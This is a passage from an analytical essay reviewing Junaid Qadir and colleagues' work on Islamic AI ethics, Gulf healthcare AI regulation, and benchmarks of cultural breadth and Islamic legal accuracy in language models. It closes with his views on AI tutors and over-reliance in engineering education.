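The 2025 healthcare proposal is the closest of the four papers to practical regulation. Solaiman is the first of its six authors, Qadir the third and Ghaly the fourth. They called it the "true lifecycle approach", published it in *npj Digital Medicine*, and offered the Gulf states as a model for the world. Solaiman (2025) later explained the approach in more detail in *From Bench to Bedside*.

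It covers three phases: research and development, approval for the market, and use in practice. Regulators have usually approved "locked" medical software, which always gives the same output for the same input. Some AI systems keep learning after approval, so they may no longer behave as they did when tested. A program for reading chest X-rays could pass every test in January and be making new mistakes by June. Checks at the approval stage would not catch this, so hospitals also need rules for after approval.

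Solaiman acknowledges that the World Health Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration already have similar approaches that cover the whole life of a product, but considers them too technical. The WHO's recommendations, for example, don't include ways for a patient to get redress. Solaiman wants to build consent, confidentiality and other patient protections into every phase. If the X-ray program misses a tumour, the patient should know whom to complain to and what the hospital owes them.

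The Gulf model combines the work of several countries. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), Saudi Arabia has added AI requirements to its rules for medical devices, and Abu Dhabi and Dubai have issued AI policies with the force of law. Qatar has guidelines for healthcare AI research. Solaiman, one of the authors, led a grant to develop them, so he is partly recommending his own work.

BMJ Future Health also reports that the authors acknowledge the model works partly because government in the Gulf is more centralised. A country that divides power between national and regional governments, or between several regulators, might find it much harder to copy. To show that these rules make patients safer, someone would have to compare what happens to patients with and without them.

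### Why people outside the tradition should agree

Raquib, Qadir and their co-authors hope to contribute to a shared global standard, so they need reasons that also persuade non-Muslims. Their most practical argument is that the world's roughly two billion Muslims are more likely to accept a code that comes from their own tradition than one that seems foreign. This is plausible, and it gives Pakistan or Qatar a good reason to take the framework seriously, but it gives Brazil or Japan much less reason to adopt it.

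They also point out that Islamic virtues overlap with those of other religious and philosophical traditions. This makes it easier to agree on particular rules, but a Buddhist who accepts a rule because Buddhism already includes it gains no reason to accept the maqāṣid. The overlap is smallest for the objective of protecting religion. A secular government could ban an AI system for endangering lives but would be unlikely to ban one for weakening people's faith.

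Qadir and his co-authors argue that AI ethics can't rest on "specific cultural outlooks" because the problems are global. This makes their own framework harder to defend, since it is based on revelation and sets aside the philosophical question of how to define the good. They would say that revelation is not just another cultural outlook, but they would need a separate argument to persuade someone who doesn't believe in it.

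Elmahjub's proposal faces less of this difficulty because it presents Islamic ethics as a contribution to a global debate that the West has dominated. AbuTaleb and colleagues also face less of it, since they write mainly for Muslims.

The healthcare proposal largely avoids the problem. Consent, confidentiality and the duty not to harm patients are already part of medical law in most of the world, so a hospital in Norway could accept the approach without accepting any Islamic beliefs. Cultures still apply these principles differently. Solaiman notes that consent is more individual in the West, while families play a larger part in China and the Middle East. Two hospitals that both consider consent essential could therefore disagree about whether a patient's son may give it.

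### Advanced AI

In most of his work on ethics, Qadir attributes the danger of AI to people and companies that use it badly. In early 2022, he and his colleagues wrote that AI had succeeded mostly at narrow tasks and was nowhere close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. ChatGPT was released later that year, and their description does not fit today's models.

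They also suggested that keeping people involved in decisions could avoid the problem of AI systems whose goals conflict with human values. This works only if those people can recognise a bad decision and have time to stop it, which gets harder as the systems become faster and more capable. The worst outcome they describe is people losing basic rights and freedoms to technology corporations. The paper with Raquib briefly mentions that critics including Elon Musk and Bill Gates see a danger to human civilisation, but neither paper discusses human extinction or an AI system escaping human control.

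The points agreed in Lahore could still apply to such risks. The participants put preventing harm before gaining benefits, which favours caution. They also gave more weight to certain or highly probable harms and benefits than to speculative ones. Someone who thinks people will probably lose control of advanced AI could use these rules to argue for stopping its development, while someone who thinks the danger is remote could use them to argue for continuing, because AI is already helping patients.

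## His tests of language models and his views on AI in teaching

Since 2025 Qadir has also tested language models, mostly with the same small group. The group includes Abdullah Mushtaq, Rafay Naeem and Ibrahim Ghaznavi, who were at ITU, his old university in Lahore, when they began, and Imran Taj, who works at Zayed University in the United Arab Emirates. Their first tests measure how many cultures a model draws on in its answers, and the later ones check whether its statements about Islam are correct.

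### Multiplexity

The cultural tests start from multiplexity, the view that reality and knowledge have several levels and that different civilisations' outlooks can coexist. The Turkish sociologist Recep Senturk and his colleagues set it out in a 2020 book, drawing on Islamic thought. In *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) describe its two pillars: reality has physical, metaphysical and divine levels, and people gain knowledge through intuition and revelation as well as reason. The opposite is a "uniplex" outlook, which favours empirical, secular knowledge and sidelines other kinds.

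Senturk also distinguishes open civilisations, which live alongside others, from closed ones, which try to absorb or dominate them. Qadir and his co-authors think today's language models resemble closed civilisations because the models were trained mostly on Western texts and present one outlook as universal.

Multiplexity is more tolerant than a single religious code, but it isn't neutral. It has a place for people who believe only the physical world exists, but only as people who have missed some levels of reality. A secular reader could share the worry about Western bias without accepting a divine level of reality, and the tests don't depend on such a level existing.

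### Counting cultures

*WorldView-Bench* (Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 175 open questions, 25 in each of seven categories: ethics, religion, lifestyle, cultural norms, traditions, history and technology. One question is whether artefacts taken in colonial times should go back to their countries of origin. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the questions, another model criticised them, and two human experts made the final decisions.

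The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Command-R, DeepSeek R1 (a 32-billion-parameter version) and the Qatari model Fanar. GPT-4o then sorted every reference in the answers into one of eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and "Others", which covers smaller cultures and references unrelated to culture.

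If *pᵢ* is the share of references in class *i*, the score is:

*S* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ* / log 8

The score is 0 if all the references fall in one class and 1 if they are spread evenly over all eight. An even split between Western and Islamic references gives 0.33. A split of 92% Western and 8% Islamic gives about 0.13, the average for the eight models. Apart from "Others", Western references were by far the most common, even in Fanar's answers.

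The group tried two remedies. Instructions based on multiplexity doubled the average score to 0.26, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing best at 0.56. The second was a team of models in which each represented one culture and another merged their contributions. The team scored 0.94, but the group could build it only with GPT-4o, so that score comes from one model, while 0.26 is an average of eight. The earlier audit in *Toward Inclusive Educational AI*, with 47 questions and four models, found the same pattern, with scores of about 0.03 at first, 0.19 with instructions and 0.98 with a GPT-4o team.

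The team's high score is not very impressive, because its design required it to give each role an equal turn. The score is very close to 0.936, which is what the formula gives if the seven named cultures share the references equally and "Others" gets none.

This doesn't show that the team's answers represented the cultures any more accurately. An answer about colonial artefacts could give one sentence each to Confucius, Simón Bolívar and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, get all three wrong, and still score well. A careful answer from within one tradition would score 0. So would an answer that mentions no culture, because its references would all count as "Others". The roles also encourage stereotypes. The group told the Islamic agent to stand for faith, morality and justice and to cite the Quran and scholars like al-Ghazali, although Muslims disagree about many of the questions.

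The group chose not to use human labels for the answers, partly because annotators have biases. But GPT-4o has biases too, and it both wrote the winning answers and scored them. A better check would be to ask people from each culture whether the answers describe their views accurately, without telling them which system wrote each answer.

The worry about a Western bias is still reasonable. Mushtaq and colleagues cite a separate test in which models made about 1.5 times as many factual errors about sub-Saharan Africa as about North America. That is stronger evidence than the cultural score, because the test compared answers with facts.

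### Essays on Islam, with models as judges

The group next tested accuracy. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars and had GPT-4o, Fanar and Ansari each write an essay on every title. Ansari is an Islamic chatbot that runs on commercial models and looks up passages in the Quran and Hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did).

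OpenAI's o3 model scored the 150 essays from 1 to 5 on six criteria, using tools to check quotations. GPT-4o averaged 3.90, Ansari 3.79 and Fanar 3.04. All three did worst or nearly worst on citations, where Fanar scored 1.82. A second AI judge compared the three essays on each title and picked the best on each of four criteria. It chose Ansari 116 times out of 200, GPT-4o 84 times and Fanar never.

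The two judges disagree on Islamic accuracy, the most important criterion. The first gave GPT-4o a higher mark, 3.93 against Ansari's 3.68. The second rated Ansari the most accurate on 42 of the 50 titles, using the same essays and checking tools. At least one judge must be unreliable on accuracy, and one human reviewer, who approved the output without changes, is not enough to settle which. Both judges ranked Fanar last, so that result is clearer, but the group still needs to test it in Arabic, the language it was mainly built for.

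### Islamic law

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *IslamicLegalBench*, used a better method, because their judge had an answer key. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 legal texts from the past 1,200 years and extracted 271 questions and answers. The texts come from seven schools of law: Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i, Hanbali, Zahiri, Zaydi and Twelver Shi'i. The group turned this material into 718 test questions of 13 types:

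- **Low complexity (six types):** naming a book's school, author or century, saying whether it covers a concept, saying whose opinions it cites, and recalling a maxim or an article of a legal code.
- **Moderate (three types):** listing the conditions for a contract, comparing two rules, and summarising what articles of a code require.
- **High (four types):** explaining the reason for a rule, applying it to a new case, comparing jurists' positions, and linking a rule to a general maxim.

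Fifty-one of the questions contain a deliberate mistake, such as calling a well-known Hanafi book Maliki, to test whether the model flags the error. The table gives results for prompts that included a few worked examples.

| Model | Correct | Invented content | False premises accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 21.3% | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 19.2% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 27.5% | 7.8% |
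| Grok-4 | 61.7% | 27.6% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.2% | 33.8% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.9% | 38.1% | 47.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.8% | 31.7% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.7% | 59.2% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 57.4% | 72.5% |

Five of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises (the abstract gives six). None declined to answer more than 4% of the time, so a user would get little warning that an answer was wrong.

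The models did worst where they needed exact wording. GPT-5 averaged 76% on the low-complexity types, 54% on the moderate ones and 65% on the high ones. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that a model can discuss the reasons for a rule using general knowledge, but can repeat a list of conditions only if it has learned that list.

Their example is the *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The answer key gives six conditions set by the jurist Abu Hanifa. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added two more, that the goods must be available and that the contract must name the place of delivery, and the judge marked both as invented. But the *Hidaya*, a standard Hanafi manual from the twelfth century, attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa, and the seventh is that the contract must name the place of delivery if the goods are costly to move. At least one of the "invented" conditions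 is a real Hanafi rule, so the model may have lost marks for a correct addition.

The percentages for invented content need similar care because the paper's definition covers every wrong answer, including ordinary mistakes. The published tables don't always follow this definition. For questions about maxims, they show GPT-5 with 24% wrong answers but only 6% invented content.

The overall scores are averages of the 13 types, so a type with 5 questions counts as much as one with 267. GPT-5 got 553 of the 718 questions right, so it would score 77% if every question counted equally. But the 267 questions about whether a book covers a concept are probably too easy, because the answer seems to be "yes" almost every time. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model overall, got 98% of them right. Without them, GPT-5's score falls back to 67%, so the published figure is a fair summary.

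The judge was again o3, but this time two experts in Islamic law independently marked a sample of 140 answers. They agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and the paper reports about 82% agreement between the experts and o3. This check makes the marking much more trustworthy than in the essay study, though it can't correct a mistake in the answer key.

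Worked examples raised the average score by only about 0.1 of a point, as four models gained more than a point and others lost as much. Acceptance of false premises rose from 37% to 41%. Elmahjub and colleagues conclude that developers need to train models on many more Islamic legal texts. That would probably help, but the group tested the models without letting them look anything up. A model that can search the 38 books might do much better without new training, and the group plans to test this next.

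They also asked only in English and, where they could, picked books that are rarely discussed online. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by memory alone, but it also makes the test harder than ordinary use, since few Muslims who ask a chatbot about a loan want to know what a specific page of a particular manual says.

A short set of instructions doubled the cultural score in WorldView-Bench, while examples did not change legal accuracy. Prompts can easily change which cultures a model mentions, but they can't give it a rule it never learned. This is another reason to read the cultural score as a measure of what models tend to include.

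### Newer models and later tests

In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) describe the legal test as a measure of the depth of legal reasoning, although they list it as an Arabic test when it is in English. Their own test has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Quran, Hadith and Islamic law. Of the 26 models they tested, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 93.8%, and the lowest score was 39.8%.

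GPT-5 scored 89.9% on IslamicMMLU's multiple-choice questions, against 67.7% on IslamicLegalBench. Since the model is the same, the difference must come largely from the tests. Choosing from four options is easier than writing out six conditions, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. IslamicMMLU also has 800 questions that test which of the four main Sunni schools a model prefers. All four options are correct, one for each school. This deals with disagreement among Muslims better than the single "Islamic" class in WorldView-Bench.

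In *JaleesBench*, Kadous and Olsen (2026) accept IslamicLegalBench as a test of knowledge but argue that knowing the law is different from giving good advice. They wrote 140 moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell colleagues what a credit-stealing co-worker is "really like", and had the user push back once after the model's first answer. Two AI judges rated the advice from −1 (harmful) to +1 (excellent) by the standards of a classical collection of Hadith.

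When the user didn't mention being Muslim, Ansari scored 0.48, GPT-5.5 0.28, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.23 and Gemini 3.5 Flash −0.26. With a one-page guide to giving good advice, GPT-5.5 scored 0.87 and Claude 0.84, both above Ansari's 0.66 with the same guide. Kadous helped build Ansari, so its first place without the guide should be treated with some caution, but the result with the guide is unfavourable to his own product. GPT-5.5 and Claude also gave better advice after a user misquoted a religious ruling, which suggests that newer models are good at spotting this kind of false premise.

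### What engineers should learn

Before ChatGPT was released, Qadir co-wrote *Get Out of the BAG!* (2022) with Javed, Nasir and other colleagues. They used software to find common themes in 166 university courses that covered AI ethics. They found that courses tended to teach students to build AI, assess it or govern it, depending on the department, and they wanted teachers to cross those boundaries.

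He extended the argument with the idea of multiplexity, first in a 2022 paper on educating engineers for wisdom as well as skill, then in a 2024 paper with Senturk that compares generative AI to a wild horse. He and Senturk propose that students learn about AI together with ethical, philosophical and religious ideas from several civilisations. An experiment could show whether such a course changes how engineers work, but it could not prove their view of what education is for.

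His first paper on ChatGPT, written for the 2023 EDUCON conference on engineering education, also presents arguments rather than measurements. He thought the program could give students personal feedback and explanations and create realistic simulations for practice. He warned that it could spread bias and false information, help students cheat, and put people out of work. He called it impressive but flawed, and wanted teachers to adapt to it because better systems would follow.

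By 2025 he was also worried about whether language models were culturally suitable for education. *Toward Inclusive Educational AI* concludes that they are unsuitable without further adjustment. Its evidence is weaker than this suggests, because 20 of its 47 questions are about mathematics, design, laboratory work or optimisation. A good explanation of how to solve an equation may not mention any culture, so a low score on such a question doesn't show a fault in the model. The conclusion is easier to defend for history or ethics.

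### From one student to a class

At EDUCON 2025, Qadir presented lessons from a customised GPT chatbot for undergraduates, and his group proposed teams of language models to help with final-year design projects. He has also co-written papers on practising job interviews in virtual reality and on teaching Arabic with generative AI.

DBLP lists three more papers from January 2026, each with different co-authors. The first, with Muhammad Adil Attique, Saleha Shoaib and Ghaznavi, is about whether chatbots can coach engineering students towards mastery as well as give them information. For example, a chatbot can explain why a beam in a student's design would break, but a good coach might also notice that the student always picks a formula before sketching the forces.

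The second, written with Muhammad Salman Khan, moves from individual prompts to "collective intelligence" in the classroom. If 30 students each ask a chatbot for a bridge design, they may get 30 similar answers and never talk to each other. Comparing and criticising the answers together requires them to explain why one is better.

The third, with Muhammad Mumtaz, is about human-like AI tutors and the paradox of automation, an old problem in engineering. The more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get at doing its job, and the less able they are to take over when it fails. A student who always asks a friendly tutor may struggle in an exam, just as a pilot who nearly always uses the autopilot may struggle in an emergency.

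His emphasis seems to have changed since 2023. Most of the early warnings were about bad answers and dishonest students, problems that better models and stricter rules could partly fix. The paradox of automation applies even when the answers are right and the student is honest, and a better model could make the paradox worse.

The best-known evidence on this comes from other researchers. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without chatbots. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided the harm.

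The experiment supports Qadir's concern about over-reliance and his choice of a customised chatbot over an ordinary one. It is less relevant to his idea of using AI collectively, because the students worked alone. A group might catch a chatbot's mistakes, or one member might copy the answer for everyone.
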